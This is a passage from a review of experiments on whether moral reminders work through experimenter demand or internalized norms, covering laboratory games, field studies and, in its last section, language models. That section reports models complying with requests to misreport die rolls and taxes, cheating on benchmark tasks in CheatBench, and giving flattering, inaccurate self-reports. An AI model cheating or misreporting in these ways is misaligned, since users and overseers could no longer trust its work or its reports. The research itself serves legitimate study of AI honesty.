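With the weak hints, the smallest reduction is 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8 grids and the largest is 6.4 − 4.6 = 1.8. Demand could therefore account for up to 0.7 grids of the measured 1.5-grid reduction. Stronger hints make the assumptions safer but widen the range. With the strong hints, the limits are 4.9 − 6.1 = −1.2 and 7.2 − 3.8 = 3.4. That range includes zero, so it would not show that the reminder works.

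Researchers can still use the strong hints by comparing groups that received the same one. If a hint leaves everyone certain of what the researcher wants, the difference between people with and without the reminder can't come from different guesses. In the invented example, the reminder lowers claims by 1.1 grids after either strong hint (4.9 − 3.8 and 7.2 − 6.1). On this estimate, the other 0.4 of the measured reduction was due to demand. The calculation also assumes that people with and without the reminder are equally willing to oblige. Researchers can test this by checking whether the hints move both groups by the same amount, as they do here.

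De Quidt and colleagues used the method to measure how pay affects the number of times people press keys. Pay raised performance by 0.69 standard deviations. The range for this effect was 0.67 to 0.75 with weak hints and 0.23 to 1.21 with strong hints. Both ranges are above zero, so people really did work harder for money. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the same combination of opposing hints to test whether an unscrupulous researcher could fake a result. They ran four classic comparisons in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and the hints never eliminated or reversed an effect.

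### When a moral reminder breaks the assumptions

In their 2026 review, de Quidt and colleagues judge that bounding works well when good design leaves doubts about demand. Moral reminders are harder to handle than pay for pressing keys, partly because the reminder can be a stronger cue than the hint. In the model, a participant combines the two according to Bayes' rule:

$$E[h] = \frac{c + t}{1 + ct}$$

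Here $c$ is the strength of the cue already in the experiment and $t$ is the strength of the hint, both between −1 and 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reminder strongly suggests the researcher wants low, truthful scores ($c = -0.8$), and that a hint suggests the opposite a little less strongly ($t = 0.6$). The participant's belief is then about −0.38. She still thinks the researcher probably wants a low score, so her claim stays below the natural one. The hint for higher scores therefore does not produce an upper limit for the reminder group, and the calculated minimum effect of the reminder is too large.

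This could easily happen with a message as explicit as Dal Bó and Dal Bó's golden rule. A participant who has just read that contributing everything is moral may not believe a researcher who then says she is expected to keep her points. She may also wonder whether the study is really about the contradiction.

The hints may also change the natural action, which the method assumes is fixed. If asking people to inflate their scores reminds them of honesty, they may claim less, and the hint again gives no proper upper limit. Telling people that the researchers expect higher scores could have the opposite effect by suggesting that others inflate theirs. The limits would then still contain the right answer but be wider than necessary.

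Defiance may also be more common after a reminder than it was in the dictator and investment games. A few defiers don't invalidate the method, because it requires only that participants comply on average. But if a preachy message annoyed enough people, the hints for higher and lower scores could each move the average in the opposite direction.

Even for ordinary tasks, nobody can test whether the hints are strong enough, because that would require observing the natural action. De Quidt and colleagues looked instead at five earlier dictator game studies that had changed the setting in ways that may alter demand, such as giving participants more anonymity. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. By comparison, giving was 17% lower after the weak hint to give less than after the weak hint to give more, and the same comparison for the strong hints showed a 42% difference. The weak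 hints therefore had about as large an effect as the average change of setting, though some changes had a larger effect than the weak hints.

A researcher may sometimes prefer not to remove demand. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter can play the part of a real authority, such as an employer. A company that wants to know how staff will respond to a manager's reminder about expense claims should count their wish to please the manager as part of the effect.

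### Telling participants the hypothesis

The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018) asked the same question about survey experiments in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions emphasized the group's right to free speech. Another tested whether the name on a résumé affected the applicant's chances. Before the experiments, Mummolo and Peterson gave some respondents a hint about the purpose, told others the hypothesis, and told different groups to expect opposite results.

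None of this changed the results on average. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents money to answer in line with the hypothesis. The money sometimes made a difference, but they detected none when they pooled all the experiments. They conclude that people have a limited ability to adjust their answers to a researcher's expectations, even when they have a reason to.

That conclusion may not carry over to moral reminders. A participant in a survey experiment who wants to help the researcher sees only one version of the article or résumé. She must work out how that version is expected to change her answer, and she may not know what she would have answered otherwise. Helping is much simpler for a participant who has just read a message about honesty, because she only has to report her true score.

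A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), suggests that respondents may not have responded to the information because they were not paying attention. De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence for this. About 65% of their nationally representative panel failed an attention check, and those who passed responded significantly more to the hints. But inattention can't explain every null result, because the participants in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* had clearly taken in the hints but did not act on them.

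Online participants may also have unusually little reason to please a researcher. According to a World Bank blog post, the people in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments never met the researchers, did not expect to deal with them again and had very little money at stake. People who have received a large grant from an aid programme and think their answers might affect the next one have much more reason to please. So, to a lesser degree, does a student who lists the Ten Commandments in front of an experimenter in a laboratory.

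### A reminder that moves behaviour both ways

Someone who becomes more honest to please a researcher should do so in every task where the researcher seems to want honesty. A reminder that increases honesty in one task and reduces it in another is therefore hard to explain this way. Çıbık and Sgroi (2021), in *The Effect of Self-Awareness and Competition on Dishonesty*, found such a pattern with 892 online participants. Some wrote about a recent time they had been completely honest. Others wrote about a time they had been dishonest for their own benefit, either harming someone or harming no one. The control group wrote nothing.

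All of them then did two tasks, each at low and high stakes. One was a version of the grid task that paid 10 or 30 cents for each grid they claimed to have solved. In the other, a stranger chose between two ways of dividing money with the participant, but only the participant could see the amounts. In the low-stakes version, Option A gave the participant $1 and the stranger $1.20, and Option B reversed the amounts. Before the stranger chose, the participant sent a message saying which option would earn the stranger more. She could earn an extra 20 cents if she lied and the stranger believed her, or an extra $2 in the high-stakes version.

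The people who wrote about themselves claimed fewer grids on average than the control group (about 5.0 versus about 5.8). But a larger share of them sent the dishonest message, both at low stakes (53% versus 39.4%) and at high stakes (59% versus 50%). The topic they wrote about made little difference in either task. At low stakes, those who had described their own honesty lied the most (57.6%), but they did not differ significantly from the other people who wrote.

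A simple wish to please the researcher does not explain these results well. People who had just described being honest and wanted to please the researcher should have sent more honest messages, and those who wanted to defy the researcher should have cheated more in both tasks. Demand could explain the results only if writing made people think the researcher wanted modest scores in one task and lies in the other.

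Çıbık and Sgroi had predicted the reversal. They argue that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their idea of themselves, and can reduce the discomfort either by behaving better or by deciding that the behaviour is acceptable. The message task makes the second easier because the researcher offers the lie as one of two options, the stranger makes the final choice, and the two players compete. But competition alone does not seem to cause the reversal. In a second wave with 368 people, Çıbık and Sgroi made the grid task competitive by paying only those whose claims were in the top half. The control group claimed more than before, 7.9 grids at low stakes, but people who had written about themselves claimed only 5.4.

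After the tasks, participants also estimated the chance that the experimenter had expected them to behave honestly, which served as a check on demand. In the first wave, the average was 65% among those who had written and 66% in the control group, so writing does not seem to have changed what people thought the experimenter expected. In the second wave, those who had written gave a lower figure than the control group (66% compared with 82%), yet they claimed fewer grids. This is useful evidence, but the question covered all the tasks together, so it could not detect participants who thought the experimenter expected honesty in one task and lies in the other. The question was also about what the experimenter expected, which is not always what the experimenter wants.

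Çıbık and Sgroi also argue against demand by noting that the people who lied most in the message task gave the least when they could donate part of their bonus to the researchers. This evidence is weaker because it does not show why writing changed the amount of lying. It shows that liars tended to be less generous, and they gave less to a cancer charity too.

A more serious weakness is the passive control group. Writing about oneself before a task can bring a moral standard to mind, but it also takes effort and may leave people tired, bored or feeling entitled to more money. Tired people might honestly solve fewer grids, and the study had no checked scores that could rule this out. People who feel they have earned a larger bonus might be readier to lie to a stranger for it. Together, these effects could produce the observed pattern without any influence from people's moral standards. Çıbık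 and Sgroi chose this control because writing about something neutral, such as a holiday, might also affect people's mood or start them thinking about morality, and they add that the writing task was short.

The passive control created a second problem. Çıbık and Sgroi removed 218 people from the first wave and 337 from the second for writing irrelevant text. Only the writing groups could be screened this way, so those groups lost about a quarter of their members in the first wave and more than half in the second, while careless people stayed in the control group. Random assignment no longer guaranteed that the groups were alike, and in the second wave the groups clearly differed. The remaining writers scored 0.71 on an ethics questionnaire that everyone had completed before the writing task, while the control group scored 0.44. Among the remaining writers, 50% were married, compared with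 76% of the control group.

This selection could explain much of the difference in the grid task, where a careless person may type any number up to 20. It is less likely to explain the difference in the messages, because careless people who picked one of the two at random would lie about half the time, which would have pushed the control group's 39.4% up towards 50%. The increase in lying is therefore harder to dismiss than the drop in claimed grids, but it could still result from having to write anything at all. A control group that wrote about an unrelated subject and faced the same screening would remove most of this doubt.

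## Reminders in private, in the field and after they stop

Experimenter demand should weaken when the researcher cannot see who chose what, when people do not know that they are in an experiment, and when the reminder has ended. An internalized norm should still guide behavior in all three cases, though people may stop thinking about it once the reminder is gone.

### Choices the experimenter cannot see

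In most dictator games, the person dividing the money is anonymous to the other player but not to the researcher. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that this explained some of the generosity economists had observed. Participants might worry that a selfish choice would make them look greedy or keep them from being invited to later experiments. Hoffman and colleagues also worried that their own instructions created experimenter demand, since these told some participants that they had earned the better position by doing well in a quiz.

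They therefore devised a double-blind procedure, in which nobody could find out what any individual had done. Fourteen students sat in one room and fourteen in another, with one more student as monitor. Each student in the first room took an unmarked envelope and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. The student kept any ten of these and left the rest for someone in the other room, so all the envelopes came back equally thick. The other two envelopes held only blank slips, so a recipient who got no money could not be sure that anyone had been selfish.

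Of the 36 students who had money to share across three sessions, two thirds left nothing, and 84% left a dollar or less. These offers were significantly lower than in all but one of the other versions the team compared. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that people still shared about 40% of the time in a later, fully anonymous game by Hoffman, McCabe and Vernon Smith.

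The double-blind version differed from the others in more than privacy. For example, it used separate rooms and paid a larger show-up fee. The procedure is also a demand characteristic, because a researcher who works so hard to hide selfish choices seems to expect them. *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory* (Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011) changed only the anonymity in three of the games economists use most often to study concern for others, and found no significant effect in any of them. This comparison is cleaner, so it is doubtful that being visible to the experimenter makes people much more generous.

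These experiments did not include a moral reminder. To learn whether a reminder's effect depends on people being observed, a researcher would have to test it both with and without privacy. The result could still mislead, because privacy may increase cheating and so leave more for the reminder to reduce. Suppose people inflate their scores by one grid when the researcher can identify them and by three when they are anonymous. A reminder that halves cheating in both cases would lower claims by half a grid in the first and one and a half in the second, so it would seem to work better in private even though its relative effect was the same.

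Anonymity removes people's fear of being judged, as hiding the answers from the speaker did in Kelman's experiment, but it does not remove their wish to help the study. In the double-blind game, the monitor recorded each envelope's contents without names, so a student could still raise or lower the average to help the researchers. To remove that wish too, researchers need to observe people who do not know there is a study.

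### Honesty at the newspaper stand

Austrian publishers sell newspapers in the street from plastic bags with a cashbox attached, and trust customers to pay. Pruckner and Sausgruber (2009), in *Honesty on the Streets*, used this system to test a moral reminder in the province of Vorarlberg. The newspaper cost 60 cents, and the publisher had not monitored payments since the early 1980s. On six days in 2004, the researchers set up stands in two towns, each bag carrying one of three messages. They put a single newspaper in each bag and came back every 40 to 60 minutes, so they could record what each customer had paid without watching anyone.

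| Message | Papers taken | Customers who paid nothing | Average payment among those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 40 | 67.5% | €0.16 |
| Price and "Stealing a paper is illegal." | 39 | 66.7% | €0.15 |
| Price and "Thank you for being honest." | 41 | 63.4% | €0.38 |

The moral message more than doubled the average payment among those who paid, but it did not significantly change how many people paid. Pruckner and Sausgruber conclude that only some customers have internalized a norm of honesty, and that the message affected only them. We would expect this if reminders work by drawing attention to a norm people already hold.

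Experimenter demand cannot explain the result, because the customers did not know about the experimenter. A wish to impress passers-by is not a good explanation either. Passers-by could see a customer drop in a coin, but probably not what it was worth, so a customer who only wanted to look honest could put in ten cents. Small payments were common at the stands without the moral message. The message raised the amount customers paid, which passers-by could hardly see.

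The customers did know that the publisher wanted to be paid. The legal warning made this at least as clear as the thanks did, yet it had no effect, so knowing this does not seem to be enough to make people pay more. But the thanks was also more courteous than the warning, and customers may have paid more to return the courtesy. Thanking people for paying the full price, without mentioning honesty, would have been a better control.

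The evidence is also limited. Only 13 people paid at the stands that showed just the price, and 15 at those with the moral message. When Pruckner and Sausgruber left out the locations they had used more than once, the effect on payments was no longer significant at the usual level.

In a separate survey, research assistants secretly recorded what customers paid and then interviewed 215 of them about social behaviour, without mentioning the newspaper. Customers who cared what others thought of them were 14 percentage points more likely to pay, and those who paid gave about 11 cents more. Perhaps some people who pay in private imagine how others would see them if they did not, in which case their honesty still depends on approval.

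Reminders may do little where the norm has largely broken down. In *Eyes on social norms*, Brudermann, Bartel and colleagues (2015) studied newspaper stands where only a minority of customers still paid as they should. Messages about what other customers did raised payments slightly at most.

### A moral appeal to late payers

The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues tested a moral appeal on credit card customers of an Islamic bank in Indonesia, with more money at stake. The experiment covered about 12,000 late-paying customers in 2015 and 2016 and is reported in Fiorin (2017), *Essays in Behavioral Economics*. The bank sent everyone a neutral reminder the day after they missed the due date. A week later, two days before the final deadline, it sent randomly chosen customers a second text. The moral version quoted the Prophet Muhammad, "non-repayment of debts by someone who is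 able to repay is an injustice", and asked them to repay.

In the control group, which received no second text, 34% made the minimum payment by the deadline. The moral text raised this share by about five percentage points. Two other texts made the same request in the same words but without the moral claim. One only pointed out that the payment had not arrived, and the other quoted the Prophet on understanding scripture. In the three monthly rounds that included all these texts, 41% of customers paid after the moral text and 35% after each of the other two.

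The text that only pointed out the missing payment is a bare request, so the experiment makes the same comparison as Dal Bó and Dal Bó, but outside the laboratory. In those three rounds, the moral content accounts for nearly all of the effect. The result is less clear across all six rounds. After adjustment for differences between months, the moral text raised repayment by 5.2 points and the bare request by 2.3. The 2.9-point gap is not quite significant by the usual standard, but the moral text did significantly better than the scripture quotation, by 4.5 points.

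The moral claim worked without the Prophet's authority. In later rounds, the bank also sent one version that did not name him and another that replaced an Arabic-derived word for "injustice" with the ordinary Indonesian one. After each of the three versions, 36% of customers paid, compared with 32% in the control group. When the bank read the plainest version to other customers and asked who might have said it, 77% did not know.

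The moral texts raised repayment by about 4 points in the less religious half of provinces and by more than 8 in the more religious half, and the pattern was similar for all three versions of the text. This fits the idea that a reminder works on people who already hold the norm. However, customers in religious provinces may also be more inclined to do what an Islamic bank asks.

### What the bank and the tax office want

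The cardholders did not know about the experiment, so they could not have been trying to help the researchers. But they knew the bank wanted its money, and the bank could see who had paid. In a field experiment like this one, the sender's wishes can have the same effect as the experimenter's wishes in a laboratory. A cardholder might repay because the moral wording makes the bank sound more determined to pursue her, or because she does not want the bank to think badly of her.

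Bursztyn's team checked whether customers took the moral text as a threat. The day after one of the deadlines, the bank phoned 95 customers and asked how committed they thought it was to collecting debts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The share who answered 4 or 5 was 76% among those who had received no second text, 67% after the bare request and 59% after a moral text. These differences could be due to chance, but if customers had taken the moral text as a threat, we would expect the share to be higher after it, not lower. The survey question did not measure whether customers felt that the bank was judging them.

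Other customers received an explicit threat, a warning that the bank reports late payers to the national credit registry, which other banks consult. The warning raised repayment by about ten points, twice as much as the moral text. But only 19% of these customers paid more than twice the minimum, compared with 23% of those who received the moral text. If the moral text had worked only as a veiled threat, its recipients should also have tended to pay just enough to avoid trouble. The difference is not quite significant, so it is weak evidence at best that the moral text worked in some other way.

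Offering a rebate also shows how much the bank wants to be paid. The bank promised 336 customers a rebate worth half their minimum payment. They were not significantly more likely to pay than the control group, but there were too few of them to rule out a moderate effect.

Official letters can imply a threat even when their wording is moral. Fiorin describes an experiment by Michael Hallsworth and colleagues with people who owed tax. A letter that presented non-payment as a deliberate choice rather than an oversight increased payment. It also increased people's expectation of punishment, and Hallsworth and colleagues think this is the more likely reason it worked.

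By contrast, nearly all the tax appeals that Dal Bó and Dal Bó reviewed had no effect on evasion. They cite, for example, an experiment in which Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod sent appeals to taxpayers in Minnesota. Such failures are evidence against the idea that people simply obey the sender, since a tax office's wishes are as obvious as a bank's and it has more power to punish. They are also evidence against the norm explanation, since the letters reminded people of a standard that many of them presumably held.

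Two differences might explain why the bank succeeded where tax offices failed. First, the bank wrote only to people who were late, whereas a tax office usually does not know who is cheating, so many of its letters go to honest people who have nothing to improve. Second, the bank's text arrived two days before the deadline, whereas a taxpayer may read a letter weeks before filling in a return and forget the norm by then. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, but a tax office could test the second by varying when it sends its letters.

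### Repeated and discontinued reminders

The moral text to late payers had no visible effect beyond the month it arrived. Customers who received it were slightly more likely than the control group to be late again the following month, though the difference was not significant. This does not rule out a small lasting effect, because people who pay one month have less money left for the next.

The same text seemed to work a second time. When customers who had received it were late again, two months to about a year later, the bank resent it to half of them. The second text raised repayment by about four percentage points, almost as much as the first, although with only 898 customers this could be chance. If the first text had taught customers a rule or permanently changed their values, the second should have had little effect.

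Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, examined repeated reminders more closely. They recruited 691 households near Kyoto, paid each about $240 and installed meters that recorded electricity use every half hour. At the start, they told one group that "substantial energy conservation will be required for the society" at times of peak demand. The day before each very hot or cold weekday, they texted these households to ask them to use less electricity during three hours of the next day. A second group received a similar text but also had to pay about 2.5 to 4 times the normal price during those hours. A control group received only the payment and the equipment.

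The households went through 15 of these days in the summer and 21 in the winter, with a break of about three months in between. The table shows the percentage by which they used less electricity than the control group during the critical hours.

| Days | Summer: moral appeal | Summer: higher price | Winter: moral appeal | Winter: higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 |
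| 4–6 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 18.5 |
| 7–9 | 0.5 | 16.0 | −0.3 | 14.8 |
| 10–12 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| 13–15 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| 16–18 | – | – | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| 19–21 | – | – | 1.1 | 15.5 |

The moral appeal had lost most of its effect by the fourth day. After the break it was as strong as at first, then faded again. Each of these estimates has a margin of error of several points, so a small saving may have remained. The higher price kept working throughout.

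When the texts stopped, the households that had received only the moral appeal used as much electricity as the control group. Those that had paid the higher price still used about 8% less during peak hours over the next three months. In a later survey, they were more likely than the control group to report using their heaters, air conditioners and other appliances economically. The two treated groups had bought efficient appliances at similar rates, so Ito and colleagues think the higher price created new habits.

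Fading is evidence against a lasting change of disposition. A household that had come to value saving electricity for society's sake should have kept saving after the first few texts, and after the last one. But fading doesn't show why the appeal worked at first. Salience easily explains the pattern, since people stop noticing a repeated message and notice it again after a long break. A reminder can also wear off without repetition. The golden rule's effect on contributions had largely gone within ten rounds, although students saw the message only once.

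Demand can explain the same pattern with the added assumption that the households became less willing to oblige the researchers, then recovered that willingness after a break. Their beliefs about what the researchers wanted should not have faded, because they knew that they were in a study and every text repeated the request. But someone who has spent several hot afternoons with the air conditioning turned down may feel that she has done her share, and be ready to help again three months later. Ito and colleagues also acknowledge that the messages may have changed behaviour by reminding households that they were being studied, which the comparison with the control group does not rule out.

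The texts gave no moral reason. Only the notice at the start mentioned society, so the texts that followed were practically bare requests. The experiment may therefore show how a request loses its effect more than how a moral reminder does. A group that received the texts without the opening notice would have helped to separate the two. A reminder from an unconnected source, such as a news report about possible blackouts, could have shown whether the households had stopped noticing the texts or stopped wanting to help.

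A lasting effect does not prove that people have internalized a norm. The households that had faced higher prices went on saving without any moral appeal, probably out of habit. The later published version of the newspaper-stand study, *Honesty on the Streets* (2013), reports supplementary evidence that the moral message still worked when it stayed up for longer, and even after the researchers had taken it down. Regular customers may have come to care more about honesty, but they may also have got used to putting in more money, or have remembered the message whenever they saw the stand. If their standards had changed, they should also have paid more at other honor-system stands, including ones that sold something else and had never carried the message.

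## Ethics reminders as instructions to a language model

Customers at the Austrian newspaper stands could read a message thanking them for their honesty without knowing that a researcher had put it there. A similar test is hard to arrange for a language model, because the ethics reminder appears in the prompt alongside the task, and developers train models to follow instructions in prompts.

Strictly speaking, a demand effect requires a belief about what the experimenter wants, and it is unclear whether models have beliefs. We can still ask whether an ethics sentence that changes a model's answer does so because it is evidence of what the person in charge wants, or because it brings in a standard that would shape the answer whatever that person wanted.

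Language models meet Rosnow and Rosenthal's three conditions for a demand effect (cue, motive and ability) more fully than most students do. The reminder is part of the text from which a model computes its answer, so it is harder to miss than a hint in a booklet. A model also loses nothing by reporting a low die roll, whereas a student who reports a true score gives up money. Training takes the place of a motive. In its later stages, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. A model therefore has more practice than most volunteers at pleasing whoever sets the task.

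Besides the reminder itself, students in an experiment can draw on the experimenter's manner, campus gossip and the look of the room. A model often has only the prompt and what it learned in training, so a single sentence can strongly affect what it infers about the operator. The size of the effect depends on how unusual the sentence is. Suppose operators who care a great deal about honest reporting include an ethics sentence in one prompt out of five, and other operators include one in one out of fifty. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sentence multiplies the odds that the operator cares by ten, which raises an even chance to about 91%. If every operator included the sentence, seeing it would not change the odds.

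### The case for norms

The same training may also instil norms. Raters can mark down lies as well as unhelpful answers, so training may leave a model with a tendency to report truthfully whether or not the prompt asks for it. A reminder would then only activate that tendency when something else in the prompt, such as a bonus for reporting high numbers, encourages misreporting. The tendency can be an internalized norm even though it began with raters' approval, because internalization depends on what sustains the tendency now.

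*Think Before You Lie* (2026) offers some support for this view. It found that reasoning made models more honest in moral dilemmas, mainly in tests of three open-weight model families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3). Reasoning adds no message about what anyone wants, so the increase in honesty looks more like an effect of salience than of compliance. But a model can use its reasoning to work out which answer the person asking would approve of, so the result is suggestive at most.

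### What a model infers from the treatment

An ethics sentence may also change a model's assumptions about the situation. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, describe this problem in experiments that use models in place of people. Researchers normally keep human participants blind to what the experiment varies, and Gui and Toubia did the same with the model GPT-4o mini. They told it that it was a customer in a grocery store, named a product and its price, and asked whether it would buy. They used 40 products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price, and asked 991 people similar questions.

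People bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. To find out why, they asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had not stated. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for the price of a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired.

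A real shopper's past stays the same when a researcher changes a price tag. A simulated shopper's past exists only as far as the model fills it in, and the model fills it in to match the price. Gui and Toubia explain this as a confusion between two questions:

$$P(\text{buy}\mid do(\text{price}=p)) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{buy}\mid \text{price}=p).$$

The expression on the left is the probability of a purchase when a researcher sets the price and everything else stays the same. The expression on the right is the probability when the price happens to be $p$, which in real stores goes along with differences in quality, season and competition. Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. No model can then answer both correctly. Since models learn mostly from text about the world as it is, they are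 likely to give the probability on the right.

Gui and Toubia did not test moral reminders, but the same could happen with them. Warnings about misreporting tend to appear where people have misreported before, or where somebody checks. A model that has learned this association could report honestly after a reminder because the reminder suggests an audit. Its honesty would then reflect neither an internalized norm nor a response to the operator's wishes.

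One way to remove the ambiguity is to state more facts. Adding customers' demographic details brought the model's answers closer to people's but did not fix the problem. Stating the price of a rival product created a new problem, because simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, as if only price mattered.

Gui and Toubia therefore propose telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt says that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer does not know this. It reduced the average error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 53 percentage points to 40. But the revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so the added information may not account for all of the improvement.

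Describing the experiment to the model suits a researcher who wants to predict how people behave, but not one who wants to know whether a reminder makes the model itself honest, because the description would reveal which behaviour is under test. It might help instead to say in the prompt that the ethics sentence was picked at random, as Dal Bó and Dal Bó told their students, without explaining its purpose.

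### Socially approved answers

Models can shift towards approved answers even when nobody asks them to. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Aadesh Salecha and Johannes Eichstaedt describe giving several models a 100-question personality questionnaire. Sometimes they cleared the conversation after every question, and sometimes they asked 20 or all 100 together. With 20 questions in one conversation, the models' answers became more extroverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Salecha compares this to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extroversion after five questions.

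A model's consistency with its own earlier answers can't fully explain the shift toward desirable answers, because the shift appeared from the beginning when the researchers said at the start that the questions were a personality assessment. Telling the model the purpose of the test was enough to produce the shift, as with a demand characteristic. Changing the order of the questions or paraphrasing them made no difference, and reversing the scale, so that high scores were undesirable, reduced the shift only a little. Eichstaedt suspects that training on human ratings contributes to the shift.

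Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) found the same tendency in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They had nine models answer as invented people with preset personalities. On ordinary rating scales, the answers were consistently much too flattering. The bias shrank substantially when the models had to choose between two about equally desirable statements, and the answers still largely matched the intended personalities. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a similar contrast for values. Models avoid reporting less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked about them directly, but reveal them in response to indirect prompts.

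Models' self-reports are also a poor guide to how they behave. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7 and to judge the kindness of one another's answers to questions from an online forum. Grok 4 gave itself a 7 but ranked sixth in the judging, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and ranked third.

A questionnaire is therefore a bad way to find out what an ethics reminder has changed. Eichstaedt suggests using tasks from behavioural economics instead, but *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out that models may recognize these as tests too.

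### Requests to cheat

Köbis and colleagues used die-roll and tax tasks of this kind. Another person or a language model acted as the agent, following each written instruction and reporting ten die rolls or an income. Human agents earned more if their reports matched what the person who wrote the instruction had intended, so those who refused to cheat gave up money.

Human and machine agents nearly always reported honestly when instructed to, but they differed in how often they complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that in the die-roll task, human agents complied with 42% of these instructions and GPT-4 with 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%.

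In the tax task, people and GPT-4 each declared the full income in 35% of cases, against the author's wishes. The gap between them arose because people often compromised, declaring part of the income in 39% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 4%.

GPT-4's honest declarations are evidence for the norm view, since the prompt asked for dishonest ones. Other models also cheated less in the tax game than in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion evokes well-known ethical norms that the die-roll task does not. However, a developer may also have trained a model specifically to refuse help with tax fraud, in which case the model is following the developer's wishes over the user's.

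Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a short message could prevent the cheating. They used three messages: the general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that it is dishonest to report a die roll inaccurately, and the prohibition on misreporting under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's request, giving six combinations. For the tax game, they kept the general message and adapted the other two.

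With no message, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, switched to mostly honest reports after any of the six messages. The other three still cheated in most cases after five of the messages, and stopped only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. Across all four models, the prohibition in that position cut the odds of compliance by more than 99%.

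In the tax game, the prohibition at the end of the request again worked best, cutting the odds by 94%. The gentler messages, when also placed there, worked better than in the die-roll task and mostly produced honest declarations from every model except Llama. The specific message had no significant effect when placed in the system prompt.

The effect of placement favours compliance over an internalized norm as the explanation. Misreporting is equally dishonest whoever points it out, so a norm gives little reason for the same prohibition to work better in one place than in another. But a prohibition at the end of a user's request seems to come from the user and so changes what the user seems to want, whereas in the system prompt it only sets the operator's wishes against the user's. Köbis and colleagues suspect that the newer models were harder to sway because their training aimed more at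 pleasing users, which also fits the compliance explanation. However, the prohibition at the end of the request was also the last text in the prompt, and text in that position might have more influence whoever seems to have written it. A researcher could test this by putting the prohibition at the start of the user's request.

### Whether a prohibition's force points to compliance

The prohibition's success might suggest that models follow instructions rather than norms. The prohibition gives no moral reason, yet it was much more effective than the general reminder, which is entirely about moral principles. If models were acting on a norm, we might expect the reminder to be at least as effective.

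However, the prohibition is also more specific. A model could follow a norm of honesty without applying it to a die game, where misreporting may look like part of the play. Naming the act makes it clear that the norm applies. Specific wording helps people too. In Zickfeld and colleagues' experiment, the most effective oath named the exact report that participants were about to make, and Köbis and colleagues expected specific messages to work better partly because of that result.

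The specific message is a good test of this objection because it names the same act as the prohibition and calls it dishonest without forbidding it. If models needed only to see that the norm applied, the message should have worked about as well as the prohibition. In the die-roll task, however, three of the four models still mostly cheated after the message, even when it came at the end of the user's request, while the prohibition in the same position stopped them. The prohibition therefore seems to work better because it is a command. At least for those three models in that task, the objection does not undermine the inference that they were following an instruction.

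A command can still work through a norm. "You are not permitted" indicates that a rule exists, and a rule can make misreporting wrong in a game where it would otherwise be harmless. A model may also have a general norm of respecting prohibitions, like the Boston residents who thought obedience was a citizen's duty. Its honesty would then come from a norm of deference, so the model would be honest only as long as the person in charge wanted it to be.

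*CheatBench* (2026) tested newer models with instructions closer to the bare request in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's experiment. It gave the models ten kinds of task in which they could cheat, including mathematics, writing and software engineering. The original prompts only implied that the work should be honest. One variant added a line telling the model to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. Another added "Don't cheat!" The table shows average cheating scores in per cent.

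| Added line | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 | 74.9 |
| "Do your own work" | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 | 79.6 |
| "Don't cheat" | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 | 58.9 |

Asking GPT-6 Astra to do its own work reduced cheating 97% as much as telling it "Don't cheat" did. The figure was 90% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 75% for Muse Spark 1.3, so most of the reduction in these three models did not depend on the word "cheat". Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. It still cheated every time in seven of the ten kinds of task when asked to do its own work, but its average cheating rate fell by 16 points when the instruction mentioned cheating.

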